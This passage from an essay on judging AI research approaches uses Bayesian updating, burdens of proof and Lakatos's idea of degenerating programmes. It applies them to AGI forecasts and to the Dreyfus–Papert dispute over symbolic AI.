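In the spy case, a good search has made the conclusion more probable, whereas in the dry cleaner's case, the conclusion comes from a rule for what to do when the evidence is insufficient. "The approach has had its chance and failed" is an argument like the one in the spy case, so its strength depends on how likely the approach was to have succeeded by now if it was ever going to succeed.

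### How much a failure proves

Probability theory makes this exact. Let S be the sufficiency claim, that developing the approach further along its own lines will produce AGI. Let N be the fact that the approach has not produced AGI so far. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of S once we take N into account:

P(S | N) = P(S) × P(N | S) / [P(S) × P(N | S) + P(not-S) × P(N | not-S)]

P(S), the prior, is the probability we gave the claim beforehand. P(N | S) is the probability of no AGI yet if the approach will eventually produce it. P(N | not-S) is the probability of no AGI yet if the approach will never produce it. This is 1, because such an approach cannot have produced AGI already.

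Not-S is true whether the approach lacks one essential ingredient or many, and whether or not another approach will succeed. N is certain in all these cases. The calculation therefore requires no facts about a rival, so the critic can use the failure as evidence without naming one.

Suppose that the prior is 0.30 and that an approach that was going to work would have had an even chance of success by now. Then P(N | S) is 0.5, and

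P(S | N) = (0.30 × 0.5) / (0.30 × 0.5 + 0.70 × 1) = 0.15 / 0.85 ≈ 0.18

The failure lowered the probability from 30% to about 18%. But suppose the computers of the time were so weak that even the right approach would almost certainly have failed, so that P(N | S) is 0.98. The probability is then 0.294 / 0.994, still about 30%. The table gives the results for other values, all with a prior of 30%.

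| Chance of no AGI by now, if the approach will eventually work | Probability that it will work, after the failure |
|---|---|
| 98% | 30% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 10% | 4% |

The top row comes close to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that past failures prove nothing. This is about right for some approaches at some times. The neural networks of the 1980s were tiny, so their failure to show general intelligence was very weak evidence about what much larger ones could do. But a defender who says that the computers were too weak has to support that claim, preferably by saying how much computing power would be enough. If the approach still fails once engineers have that much, the failure is stronger evidence against it.

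Repeated failures are also weaker evidence than critics may think if they share a cause. A hundred programs run on computers that were too slow may all have failed for that reason, so it would be wrong to halve the probability that the approach can work a hundred times. A resulting probability of 18% also doesn't justify saying that the approach "cannot" work, because it is slightly higher than the chance of rolling a six with one die.

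How much a failure counts against an approach depends partly on what its defenders forecast. Herbert Simon expected machines to do any human job within twenty years. Suppose a researcher of that time was 95% sure that symbolic AI would suffice, and 95% sure that if it did, it would succeed within the twenty years. After twenty years without success, the researcher should have been only about 49% sure that symbolic AI would suffice. The researcher could still say that the problem had turned out to need much faster computers, and this might be true. But it would mean that the researcher had underestimated the difficulty, which is a reason to trust the next forecast less.

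### The catch-all hypothesis

In physics the same calculation usually can't be done. Let T be Newton's theory and E the observed shift in Mercury's orbit. To find out how much E counts against T, one needs P(E | not-T), the probability of this shift if Newton was wrong. E is almost certain if Einstein's theory is true, but Mercury might move quite differently if some other theory is true. Before Einstein, nobody could estimate P(E | not-T), because it depended on theories nobody had thought of.

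The statistician George Barnard raised this problem in a 1962 exchange, reprinted as Barnard's *The “catch-all” factor* (2015). The probabilities of a set of hypotheses add up to one only if the set includes every possibility, and Barnard thought scientists can never list every hypothesis that might explain their data. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern Bayesian statistics, replied that they can complete the list with "something else", and that this does little harm as long as "something else" is improbable.

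In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony called this extra item the catch-all hypothesis, the hypothesis that none of the stated theories is right. Salmon (1990), in *The Appraisal of Theories*, called the probability of the evidence given the catch-all "utterly intractable", because to work it out we would have to predict the future of science.

Wenmackers and Romeijn's *New theory about old evidence* (2016) gives an example of what can go wrong. A food inspector tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20% chance if it does not. All five tests are positive. The chance of this is one in ten billion in a careful kitchen and about one in 3,000 in a careless one, so the result is more than three million times as likely if the kitchen is careless. Then she wonders whether her test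 strips are contaminated, which would make every dish test positive.

Suppose she gives contaminated strips a prior of one in a thousand and divides the rest equally between the two kitchens. After five positive tests, the probability that the strips are to blame is about 86%. She could not have found this by comparing only the two hypotheses she started with. Savage's remedy would not have helped much either, because "something else" was improbable at the start and still turned out to be the best explanation. Fitelson and Thomason (2008) argue more generally in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore* that people who reason with Bayes' theorem cannot always leave out improbable alternatives.

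Philosophers have tried several ways around the problem. Shimony suggested giving the catch-all no number at all. John Earman discussed treating it as a reserve from which scientists take some probability for each new theory. He was not satisfied with this, partly because the reserve shrinks each time, leaving less for later theories. He also thought it a poor description of scientific revolutions, in which the new theories are radically different from the old. Wenmackers and Romeijn give the catch-all a range of probabilities instead of a single value. When a new theory appears, they split it off from the catch-all and keep the ratios between the older theories' probabilities unchanged.

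Salmon's own solution was to compare two named theories and ignore everything else:

P(T₁ | E) / P(T₂ | E) = [P(T₁) × P(E | T₁)] / [P(T₂) × P(E | T₂)]

The catch-all cancels out of this equation, which only requires the probability of the evidence under each of the two theories. The equation shows which theory is more probable, but not whether either is probable. For example, Galileo's observations of Venus ruled out Ptolemy's system, in which the planets and the Sun move round the Earth. The observations fitted Copernicus's system, but they fitted equally well with Tycho Brahe's, in which the Sun moves round the Earth and the planets move round the Sun. An astronomer who had compared only Ptolemy's system with Copernicus's would have been too confident in Copernicus's.

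This gives Lakatos's rule about better theories a basis in probability. When a theory of physics makes a wrong prediction, scientists often cannot tell how much the error counts against the theory until they have a rival to compare it with. The claim that an approach will produce AGI is different. Its negation is also a kind of catch-all, but under that negation the failure has a definite probability of 1.

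The same difficulty arises when the evidence is a success. Language models are now very good at programming and mathematics, but how likely this was if they will never lead to AGI depends on what else general intelligence requires, which nobody knows. Suppose that the failure so far has lowered the probability that language models are sufficient for AGI to 18%, and that this success had a 90% chance if they are sufficient. The success raises that probability to about 40% if it had a 30% chance with an insufficient approach, but only to about 20% if it had an 80% chance. Much of the disagreement about language models concerns how likely this success would be if they were insufficient, and a critic who uses the 80% figure should explain why an insufficient approach would be expected to do so well.

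### Karnofsky on forecasts of transformative AI

The calculation also needs a prior, and one other than 30% would have changed every result. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, asked what a reasonable starting point would be. By transformative AI he meant AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, and he had in mind systems that could automate all the human work needed to speed up science and technology.

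People often react to such forecasts by saying that such a wild claim needs extremely good arguments. Karnofsky had felt this himself, and suggested that the reaction reflects a prior, meaning that some simple way of looking at the matter makes the claim seem very unlikely. For example, if a founder says their startup will be the next Google, we think of all the startups that were not, and ask what makes this one different.

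Karnofsky considered several such ways of looking at AI. One starts from the number of centuries in human history. If transformative AI arrives soon, this may be the most important century. But there have been at least 500 centuries and there may be many more, so the prior probability that any given one is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Karnofsky replied that this century is plainly not typical, since the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history.

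Another estimate uses only how long and how hard people have worked on AI without success. It resembles an old puzzle about how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow, knowing only that it has risen every day so far. The simplest answer is Laplace's rule of succession, which implies that after n years of failure, the chance of at least one success in the next m years is m / (n + m + 1). Counting from 1956, there had been 65 years of failure by 2021, so the chance of success by 2036 was 15/81, or about 19%. After a thousand years of failure, the chance of success in the next 15 years would have been only 15/1016, or about 1.5%.

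Open Philanthropy used more careful versions of the method in its report on this question and got lower figures. Its best guesses for the probability of AGI were 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Karnofsky's estimates for transformative AI were higher: more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He concluded that the difference did not amount to an enormous burden of proof, and that a few decades of failure are weak evidence about what will happen in the next few.

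Raising the probability from 13% to 50% requires evidence that is almost seven times as likely if transformative AI will arrive by 2060 as it would be otherwise. By this rough measure, the burden of proof was substantial but not extraordinary. The comparison is slightly unfair to Karnofsky, because AI could transform science without matching people at everything, so transformative AI might arrive sooner than AGI.

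A weakness of the argument is that the prior depends so much on the comparison one chooses. Karnofsky's own list includes figures from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 5. He gives good reasons for preferring the higher ones, but the argument then depends heavily on those reasons, and a sceptic who rejects them will still want far stronger evidence. The estimates also cover AGI by any route. Someone who accepts a 20% chance of AGI by 2100 must give any particular approach at most a 20% chance of producing it by then, so the claim that a particular approach will produce AGI may need much stronger evidence than the claim that AGI is coming.

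In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2025) sets a stricter standard for a more ambitious claim, that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are far more intelligent than people. He calls a claim extraordinary if it has a low prior probability, and says that its supporters need strong evidence, not just a proof that it is possible or that nothing rules it out. He grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, so he is not directly disputing Karnofsky's dates.

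But one of Thorstad's objections does affect part of Karnofsky's case. Karnofsky cites a model that extrapolates the long acceleration of economic growth and predicts explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. Thorstad points out that fast growth often levels off. A famous model from 1960 extrapolated world population growth in a similar way and predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026. Karnofsky put little weight on the economic projection and used it mainly to argue that explosive growth isn't absurd.

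*Rebooting the singularity* replies to critics such as Thorstad by separating a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one. The weak version is much easier to support and, according to the paper, nearly as worrying for AI safety. This is often a sensible response to a heavy burden of proof, because a more modest claim may be easier to support and still matter almost as much.

### The standard depends on the decision

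Criminal and civil courts use different standards of proof because their mistakes do different amounts of harm. Suppose convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, and let p be the probability of guilt. The expected harm is 10 × (1 − p) from convicting and p from acquitting, so convicting is better only if p is above 10/11, or about 91%. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%, which is roughly the standard in most civil cases.

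The same reasoning applies to an approach to AGI. People may be deciding whether to believe that it will work, whether to work on it, whether to give it all the available money, or whether to base public policy on it. There is no reason to expect these decisions to share one standard of proof. Belief needs evidence that makes the claim probable. Someone who gives the approach an 18% chance of working should therefore not believe that it will work, but this doesn't settle the other questions.

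### Working on an approach one does not believe in

The distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it goes back to the philosopher Larry Laudan, who used it in 1977 to explain how scientists can reasonably leave an established theory for a new one. The new theory almost always has less evidence behind it, and nobody can find out whether it is better until someone develops it.

In 1980, doctors agreed that excess acid, often due to stress, caused stomach ulcers. Treatments based on this theory worked reasonably well, and a well-known 1954 study suggested that bacteria could not survive in the stomach. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren nevertheless began to investigate whether bacteria cause many ulcers, and eventually won a Nobel Prize for showing that bacteria do. Fleisher (2022), in *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons*, argues that they were right to start even though most of the evidence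 at the time was against their hypothesis. One good reason to work on a theory is that it can be tested, because scientists learn something from the test even if the theory is false.

Laudan also proposed a rule for choosing what to pursue. As von Eckardt (1990) states it in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, pursuing a research tradition is rational if it is making faster progress in solving problems than any of its rivals. Von Eckardt criticises the rule, using cognitive science as the main example. Under this rule, the rapid progress of language models is a good reason to work on them, even for someone who doubts that they will lead to AGI. But the rule can mislead when the aim is distant, because an approach may solve many problems quickly and still be unable to solve the few it must solve to reach general intelligence.

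More recent accounts compare costs and benefits directly. Nyrup (2017), in *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning*, treats the choice of what to pursue as a problem in decision theory. In Nyrup's model, scientists who pursue a hypothesis may end up accepting it, rejecting it or remaining undecided. Each outcome has a value, and the expected value of the work is the sum of the three values, each multiplied by its probability. Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris (2025), in *How deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters*, subtract the expected cost in time, labour and money:

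Worth of pursuit = expected value of what we may learn − expected cost

They apply this to single hypotheses and models, but the same calculation is useful for a larger approach. Suppose an approach has a 5% chance of a payoff of 100 and costs 2 to try. Its expected value is 0.05 × 100 − 2 = 3, so someone who is 95% sure it will fail can still work on it or fund it without contradiction. If the cost rises to 6, the expected value falls to −1, even though the evidence about the approach has not changed. A critic can therefore argue against pursuing an approach by showing only that it costs too much.

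A failed attempt can have value too. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, recall that before physicists discovered the Higgs boson in 2012, they expected to learn a great deal from the Large Hadron Collider whether it found the particle or excluded it. Fischer (2025), in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, judges experiments by how much scientists would learn, how likely they are to succeed and whether they are feasible. By this measure, a very expensive attempt to reach AGI is a better investment if its supporters say beforehand what the resulting system should be able to do, because an attempt yields much less information if they can explain any result afterwards.

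Not every idea is worth pursuing, even though the standard of evidence for pursuit is low. *Judging the Worth of Pursuing* (Penn and Bauer, 2025) contrasts Ptolemy's astronomy with modern pseudoscience that puts the Earth at the centre of the universe. Both are false, but Ptolemaic astronomers responded to new observations. A critic also does not have to offer a rival project. *Sins of inquiry* (DiMarco and Khalifa) bases its whole account of which pursuits are worthwhile on how other people can criticise them.

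### Exclusive funding and public policy

Giving one approach all the money requires much more justification. Duerr and Fischer distinguish an idea worth pursuing at all from one worth pursuing more than its competitors, and even being the best of several ideas is not enough to justify exclusive funding. Suppose a funder has 4 units to spend. Spending 2 units on approach A gives a 5% chance of success, but spending the other 2 on A adds only one percentage point, because the funder supports the most promising work first. Spending 2 units on approach B gives a 3% chance. If the funder spends everything on A, the chance of success is 6%. If the funder splits the money equally and the two approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95 × 0.97, or nearly 8%. So the funder should support B despite believing that A is better. Someone who wants all the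 money for A has to show that further spending on A will still achieve more than the first spending on any other approach.

A government can need more or less evidence to act on a claim than to believe it, depending on which mistake would be worse. In Walton's example, a man called Larry picks up a gun without knowing whether it is loaded. He should handle it as if it were, even though he has no evidence that it is, because wrongly assuming it is loaded is the safer mistake. If a precaution costs $1 and would prevent a loss of $100 if an approach led to AGI, it is worth taking whenever the approach has more than a 1% chance of doing so. A government can take that precaution while agreeing with the critics that the approach will probably fail. A finance ministry would need far better evidence to borrow heavily in the expectation that AGI would pay off the debt, since the country would still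 owe the money if the critics were right.

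## When a research programme counts as discredited

Researchers can usually blame a failed prediction on some assumption other than their main theory. If they have done this for thirty years, a critic may reasonably ask whether the main theory is at fault. Lakatos proposed a test for such cases that applies to a whole research programme rather than to any single theory in it. A programme can fail it even if it has no rival.

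### Lakatos's test

Every research programme has a hard core, the claims that its researchers have decided to keep. In Newton's programme these were the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. Around the core is a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions, such as the number of planets and their masses. When a prediction fails, researchers change the belt and keep the core. The programme also includes suggestions about what to change. If a planet strays from its expected orbit, for example, a Newtonian looks for another body that may be pulling on it.

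Any theory could survive indefinitely in this way, so Lakatos set two conditions for progress, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains:

- Each new theory in the series must predict something new, which neither the earlier theories nor common knowledge would lead anyone to expect.
- Some of these new predictions must turn out to be true.

Lakatos called a research programme progressive if it predicts new facts and some of those predictions are confirmed, and degenerating if it fails either condition. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict when and where a comet would return, and it came back as he had said. Lakatos contrasted this with Marxism, whose supporters explained each surprise only after it had happened.

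Lakatos later relaxed the definition of a new prediction. Astronomers had known about Mercury's odd orbit for decades, so under the original definition Einstein's theory got no credit for explaining it. Lakatos and his colleague Elie Zahar therefore decided that a known fact also counts if the theory was not designed to explain it. This version suits AI better, since everyone knows that people can hold conversations and run errands. The nearest equivalent to a new prediction in AI is a program that can do something its designers did not prepare it for.

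Lakatos also described how a research programme can decline without making false predictions. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap set out to show how far evidence supports scientific theories. Each attempt raised smaller problems, some of which he solved, and he ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Lakatos called this a "degenerating problem-shift". Drifting to a different problem can be harmless if the new one is more interesting, but in the worst case researchers solve only problems they created themselves, while the programme can still look busy and successful to them.

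Whether a research programme is discredited is a matter of degree, and the judgement can change. Two rival programmes explained differences in IQ between groups, one by environment and the other by heredity. In 1974 Peter Urbach, working closely with Lakatos, argued that the environmental programme was degenerating. Thirteen years later James Flynn showed that people were scoring far higher than their parents and grandparents had. Heredity could not explain the rise, and the environmental programme took the lead.

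### Feyerabend's objection

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend, a friend of Lakatos who thought that science has no fixed method, objected that the test has no practical use because it sets no time limit. If funders stop supporting every degenerating programme, they will end some that would have recovered, which is the mistake Lakatos had found in Popper's rule. But if researchers may continue a degenerating programme indefinitely, nobody can use the test to decide what to do. Feyerabend compared this to a state whose police can call people criminals but can never arrest them.

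Lakatos replied that a philosopher can judge how a programme is doing at present but should not tell scientists what to work on or funders what to pay for. He did ask people who stay with a degenerating programme to admit that its predictions have failed or that it no longer makes any. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Feyerabend sent him drafts of the objection over the last six years of Lakatos's life, but Lakatos's surviving letters contain threats to demolish Feyerabend and no developed answer. The entry describes the problem as still open.

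Lakatos's reply is stronger than it looks if we separate accepting a theory from pursuing it. A long record of failed predictions is a good reason to stop believing that an approach will lead to AGI, and that belief can weaken gradually without a time limit. Whether to continue the work also depends on what it costs. A funder can stop paying on a fixed date without claiming that the programme is finished, and a few researchers can still pursue it even if success is unlikely. The demand for honesty also matters more than Feyerabend allowed, because researchers who openly admit their programme's failures will find it harder to raise large sums on the promise of AGI.

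### Dreyfus's first case against symbolic AI

Hubert Dreyfus began to criticise symbolic AI when the field was about ten years old. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, started with four predictions that Herbert Simon had made in 1957. Simon had said that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

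Dreyfus looked at four areas of AI and found that three had early successes followed by unexpected difficulties. The fourth, pattern recognition, had no easy early successes. The chess program that Newell and Simon wrote with J. C. Shaw lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. Their Logic Theorist had proved 38 of 52 theorems from a famous logic textbook in 1957, but they had made little progress on organising such programs since then. Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, wrote in 1960 that machines would be proving interesting theorems about numbers in three years, but this did not happen. Five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation over ten years. The work produced mechanical dictionaries and a better idea of how hard the problem was.

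Dreyfus compared these results with what the researchers themselves had expected, then tried to explain the pattern. He argued that a good chess player notices a weak spot because something about the whole position draws attention to it, without examining every piece in turn, and only then counts out possible moves. He called this vague awareness of everything else on the board "fringe consciousness". People also pick out what is essential in a problem, and they can leave a word or a situation ambiguous until they need to be more precise. He thought digital computers could do none of these things, because they work only on discrete, completely definite pieces of information.

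One of his examples was betting on horses. A program can consider each horse's age, jockey and past results. But the winner might depend on whether a horse is allergic to goldenrod, or whether the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner, and nobody can list in advance everything that might matter. A program that checked every possibility would never finish, and one that left some out would sometimes miss the fact that decided the race.

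Dreyfus concluded from this that there would be no significant progress in understanding language, recognising varied patterns or playing complex games like chess until engineers had a completely different kind of computer, and that the only known example of one was the human brain. He had no such machine to offer. In the meantime, he suggested that people and computers work together, with the person finding the promising part of a problem and the machine working out the details.

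Dreyfus also considered the argument that researchers should not give up on AI until a more flexible device came along. He conceded that nobody could refute it, but replied that the alchemists could have said the same. They had an early success in extracting mercury from what looked like dirt, and then spent centuries failing to turn lead into gold. He also compared AI researchers to a man who climbs a tree and reports progress towards the moon. He wrote that anyone willing to go by evidence has "only to look at the promises and the results."

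The comparison with alchemy is of limited help because we know why the alchemists failed. Chemical reactions do not change one element into another, though nuclear reactions can. In 1965 nobody had a comparable explanation of why symbolic AI had to fail, and the field was much younger than alchemy. Dreyfus himself noted that it was too early for a final test of Simon's predictions, which had two years left to run. The evidence then justified doubting the forecasts, but not yet concluding that the programme was degenerating.

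### Papert's reply

*The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968), a long and scornful MIT memo, answered this paper and two later ones. Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess. While one of Dreyfus's papers was in press, Seymour Papert arranged for him to play a new program by Richard Greenblatt, and Dreyfus lost badly. He protested that he had been describing the programs of the time, not predicting what later ones would do. His sentence did describe only those programs, but he had used their weakness as evidence about what computers could ever do.

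Papert complained that Dreyfus had no measure of progress. Anyone who calls a field stagnant has to say how to measure its progress and how much progress would refute the charge. Dreyfus had also relied mostly on a 1963 anthology of early papers, so he missed recent work. The criticism was fair, and Dreyfus turned out to be badly wrong about chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Later events supported Dreyfus in other areas. Marvin Minsky had written in 1967 that the problem of AI would be substantially solved within a generation, but by 1982 he was calling it one of the hardest that science had ever undertaken. In 1991 Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, two leading symbolic researchers, wrote that most of the current AI research they had read about was stalled.

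Papert also had an explanation for why outsiders saw stagnation. The pioneers of aviation built and flew whole aeroplanes, but later engineers worked on specialised problems, and many of them could not have built an aeroplane. He thought AI was maturing in the same way. But Carnap's programme, as Lakatos describes it, would have looked just the same. Aviation differs because its specialised work led to better aeroplanes. Symbolic AI needed a similar check on whether its technical results were making programs more generally intelligent, but neither Papert nor Dreyfus proposed one.

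Papert also objected that Dreyfus judged all possible programs by the most obvious one. Dreyfus wrote as if a computer could find an item in a long list only by reading the whole list. Papert pointed out that people use alphabetical order to find a number in a telephone directory, and that programmers had much cleverer methods. He was right, and computers now search enormous collections of text in a fraction of a second. But these methods work when the search target is already specified. They do not identify which of a million facts is relevant to a conversation, and Dreyfus later made this problem his main argument.

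Of Papert's complaints about Dreyfus, the one about the size of computers has held up best. Papert wrote that if a program failed on the machines of the 1950s, one could still ask what it would do on a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity. Dreyfus hardly considered such numbers. For instance, he wrote that a checkers program could explore all possibilities as many as twenty moves ahead. Papert put the average number of legal moves in checkers at about seven, so looking twenty moves ahead means examining 7²⁰ sequences, or about 80 million billion. At a million sequences a second, this would take about 2,500 years.

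The same arithmetic shows how much a faster machine helps. A chess position has about 30 legal moves on average, and 30⁴ is roughly 800,000, so a machine 800,000 times as fast can look four moves further ahead if it examines every possibility. In checkers it can look seven moves further, because 7⁷ is also roughly 800,000. Though it may seem small, this extra depth, together with better methods of discarding bad moves, was enough for Deep Blue to win without fringe consciousness. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second.

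Although computers are now far more than a million times as powerful as those of 1968, no system made only of hand-written facts and rules has acquired the common sense of a child. Faster computers did help to produce programs that cope with everyday language, but these programs are neural networks. Papert was right that Dreyfus could not ignore the size of computers, but the extra power helped a different approach from the one Papert was defending.

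The "unthinkable fallacy" was Papert's name for calling a procedure impossible because one cannot think how to carry it out. Dreyfus had argued that a computer cannot work out what words mean in context. Each word's meaning depends on the context, and the context depends on the meanings of the words, so the computer would have to settle every word before it could settle any of them. Papert answered with a pair of equations:

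x + y = 101

x − y = 99

Neither equation alone gives the value of x or y, but together they give x = 100 and y = 1. Unknowns can depend on one another and still have a solution. Papert was right that this kind of circularity is no obstacle in principle, and language models now interpret words in context very well.

Papert made a similar mistake himself. He thought intelligence comes from a large amount of knowledge and well-defined operations on it, and he dismissed as romantics those who expected intelligence to emerge from randomly connected, self-organising machines. A modern neural network starts with random connection strengths and adjusts them through training. A year after the memo, Papert and Minsky published the proofs about perceptrons that helped turn the field away from such networks.

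### The verdict of 1992

In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), the third edition of a book first published in 1972, Dreyfus had a better argument and a narrower target than before. He criticised what the philosopher John Haugeland called "Good Old-Fashioned AI", the programme of producing general intelligence from facts and rules. Dreyfus wrote that it had reached a dead end, at least for the time being, and was a textbook case of a degenerating research programme. He accepted that nobody had proved such AI impossible.

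His evidence was mainly about common sense. In the 1970s researchers tried to write programs that understood children's stories, and found that the programs lacked background knowledge that any four-year-old has. Minsky had hoped that cataloguing about ten million facts would be enough. Lenat took up this idea in the 1980s with Cyc, a ten-year project to write down everything that people take for granted, such as that when the president is in Washington, his left foot is there too.

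Lenat gave the example "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." A reader knows that Mary wanted the dog. If the second sentence were "She smashed it", the reader would know that she had smashed the window. Dreyfus argued that people understand such sentences by imagining how they would feel and act, rather than by looking up facts about dogs and windows. He also argued that the more facts a symbolic program has, the longer it takes to find the relevant ones, and that rules for finding them are just more items to search. People who know a subject well usually find what they need more easily, which suggests that people store and retrieve knowledge quite differently from such programs.

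John Strom and Lindley Darden examined whether AI is a degenerating research programme in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Degenerating Program?*, their 1996 review of Hubert Dreyfus's book. The question is hard to answer partly because Dreyfus did not use Lakatos's definition. Dreyfus described a degenerating programme as one that starts with impressive results in a limited area, then meets problems its methods cannot solve, and stagnates until researchers leave it for something better. Lakatos judged a programme by whether it made new predictions that turned out to be true. A programme could stagnate in Dreyfus's sense because its problems are hard, and still occasionally make such a prediction.

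The charge was still largely justified in 1992 by Lakatos's own standard, at least against the claim to produce general intelligence. Researchers had made bold predictions about general intelligence that failed, and after each failure they revised their view of how much a program had to know. The revisions produced new programs, but none led to the general ability that researchers expected next. The charge was too harsh for narrower fields. In 1996 a symbolic theorem prover settled the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, so one of Simon's predictions eventually came true by roughly the method he had in mind.

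Before neural networks returned to fashion, defenders of symbolic AI often asked Hubert Dreyfus what intelligence could be if not symbols and rules. In 1986 he and his brother Stuart suggested in reply that the brain might store something like holograms of past situations and match new situations against them. Hubert later admitted that the idea was vague and implausible, and that nobody had found anything like a hologram in the brain. The demand for an alternative had only led the brothers to defend a bad theory, which made their criticism of symbolic AI no stronger or weaker.

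### What Dreyfus got right

| What Dreyfus claimed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Chess would see no significant progress on digital computers (1965) | Wrong: a digital computer beat the world champion in 1997 |
| Translation and the recognition of varied patterns needed a different kind of computer (1965) | Wrong: neural networks do both on digital computers |
| Japan's Fifth Generation project would not build intelligent machines out of expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human experts (1986) | Right: the government closed it in 1992 |
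| Facts and rules would not produce general intelligence (1992) | Right so far |
| Substantial progress towards brain-inspired AI was highly unlikely in the foreseeable future (1992) | Wrong, though it took about twenty years |

Dreyfus rejected symbolic AI in 1965. Neural networks became popular again in the mid-1980s, but they could not do what symbolic AI had failed to do, such as understand ordinary stories, until large language models appeared more than thirty years later. If critics had to wait for a working alternative, Dreyfus would have had to keep quiet for over half a century about a programme he had largely judged correctly.

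Dreyfus did best when he judged a particular programme on its record, but he went wrong when he extended the verdict to everything a digital computer might do, including programs that nobody had written yet. He repeated the mistake in 1992, when he wrote that neural networks were probably just "getting [their] deserved chance to fail", partly because no one had any idea how to make them generalise as people do. Papert had named this kind of reasoning the unthinkable fallacy a quarter of a century earlier.

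Some of Dreyfus's reasons were also mistaken. If people need bodies and feelings to understand a sentence about a dog in a window, it is hard to see how a language model could understand it, yet language models routinely do. Because a critic can correctly predict that an approach will fail but be wrong about why, Dreyfus's success is good evidence that one can reject a programme without a replacement, but weaker evidence for his theory of human understanding.

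### Where a programme ends

A verdict on a research programme depends on what one includes in it. Dreyfus called expert systems a "first wave of defections" from symbolic AI. But expert systems consist of facts and rules, so one could equally call them a revision within the programme that kept its hard core and gave up the hope that a few general methods would be enough. If they belong to the programme, both their successes and their failures count in judging it.

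Deep Blue is harder to classify. It represented chess positions explicitly and searched through possible moves, much as Newell and Simon's definition of a symbol system requires. If the programme's hard core is the claim that symbol systems can act intelligently, Deep Blue was a success for the programme. But Newell and Simon also believed that people think using selective rules of thumb, and that programs should do the same. Deep Blue relied much more on examining a huge number of positions, so it did little to support this second idea. Dreyfus had noticed something similar in 1965. The most successful theorem prover of the time, by Hao Wang, proved all 52 of the textbook theorems in under five minutes without using rules of thumb.

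A defender can protect a programme by describing its hard core very broadly. If the core of symbolic AI is only that a digital computer can be intelligent, then every success of neural networks is a success for symbolic AI, and hardly anything could count against it. But that broad claim is no reason to write down ten million facts. A defender who counts a success under the broad version cannot then use it to support the narrower claim that would justify such work.

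Critics can also redefine the approach they reject. Dreyfus wrote about digital computers in general in 1965, but about systems of facts and rules in 1992. He had good reasons for the change, and the later claim is better. But the change also saved the core of his view after some of his predictions had failed, which is what he accused his opponents of doing.

When researchers change an approach and it starts to work, two questions help to decide whether they have developed it or replaced it. The first is whether the hard core gave them a reason to expect the change to help. Newton's theory gave astronomers a reason to look for unknown planets, so finding one was a success for the theory. The idea that intelligence consists in applying explicit rules gives no reason to let a network learn from examples without any. The second question is which part of the new system produces the results. If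 engineers add a neural network to a symbolic program and then find that the program fails without it, most of the credit belongs to the network. Both sides should say what they count as the hard core before they see the results, because afterwards each has a motive to choose the definition that favours it.

### Signs that an outsider can check

Popper thought that intellectual honesty means stating precisely the conditions under which one would give up one's position, as Lakatos put it in 1968. Few people in AI have done this. But an outsider who is not an expert in the methods can write down some signs of degeneration in advance and then look for them:

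- Researchers miss their own forecasts, and make new ones without explaining what they got wrong.
- They explain each failure afterwards, and the explanation does not lead to a new prediction that comes true. "The program needs more knowledge" is a useful explanation only if someone says how much more, and what the program will then be able to do.
- Systems do well on tasks that their designers prepared them for, and no better than before on other tasks.
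- Adding more of what the approach calls for, such as rules or data, brings little improvement or makes things worse.
- More and more of the work goes into problems that the methods themselves have created, and solving these does not bring the original goal any closer.
- The improvements that do occur come from ideas that the hard core gave no reason to expect.

By 1992 symbolic AI showed most of these signs as a route to general intelligence. No single sign is enough to discredit a programme, since good ones miss forecasts too. Funding and popularity are much less reliable signs. Dreyfus mentioned that the US Defense Department had spent $500 million on three AI goals without coming close to any of them, and then moved almost all its support to neural networks. He added that over 45,000 sets of the leading book on such networks were in print. The missed goals are evidence about symbolic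 AI, but the funding change and the print run mostly show what people believed at the time. Twenty years earlier, the same kind of evidence would have counted against neural networks.

The history of neural networks shows that the other signs can also mislead. An outsider in 1970 would have seen disappointed forecasts and systems that could do only simple tasks. But nobody had yet been able to try large networks with a great deal of data, so nobody could check the sign about adding more of what the approach calls for. However, if supporters say how much an approach needs and then raise the amount after each failure, that counts as a missed forecast.

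Lenat's project, Cyc, came closer than most to a fair test. He said it needed a vast collection of everyday facts, and he had a team and about ten years to build it. He gave the project a 60 percent chance of success, which he defined as a system that understood books and articles well enough to learn from them, without programmers entering the knowledge by hand. When the ten years ended in the mid-1990s, Cyc could not do this. Its supporters continued, as they reasonably could, but from then on they needed to give others a new reason to expect it to work.

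## What a proof of a limit rules out

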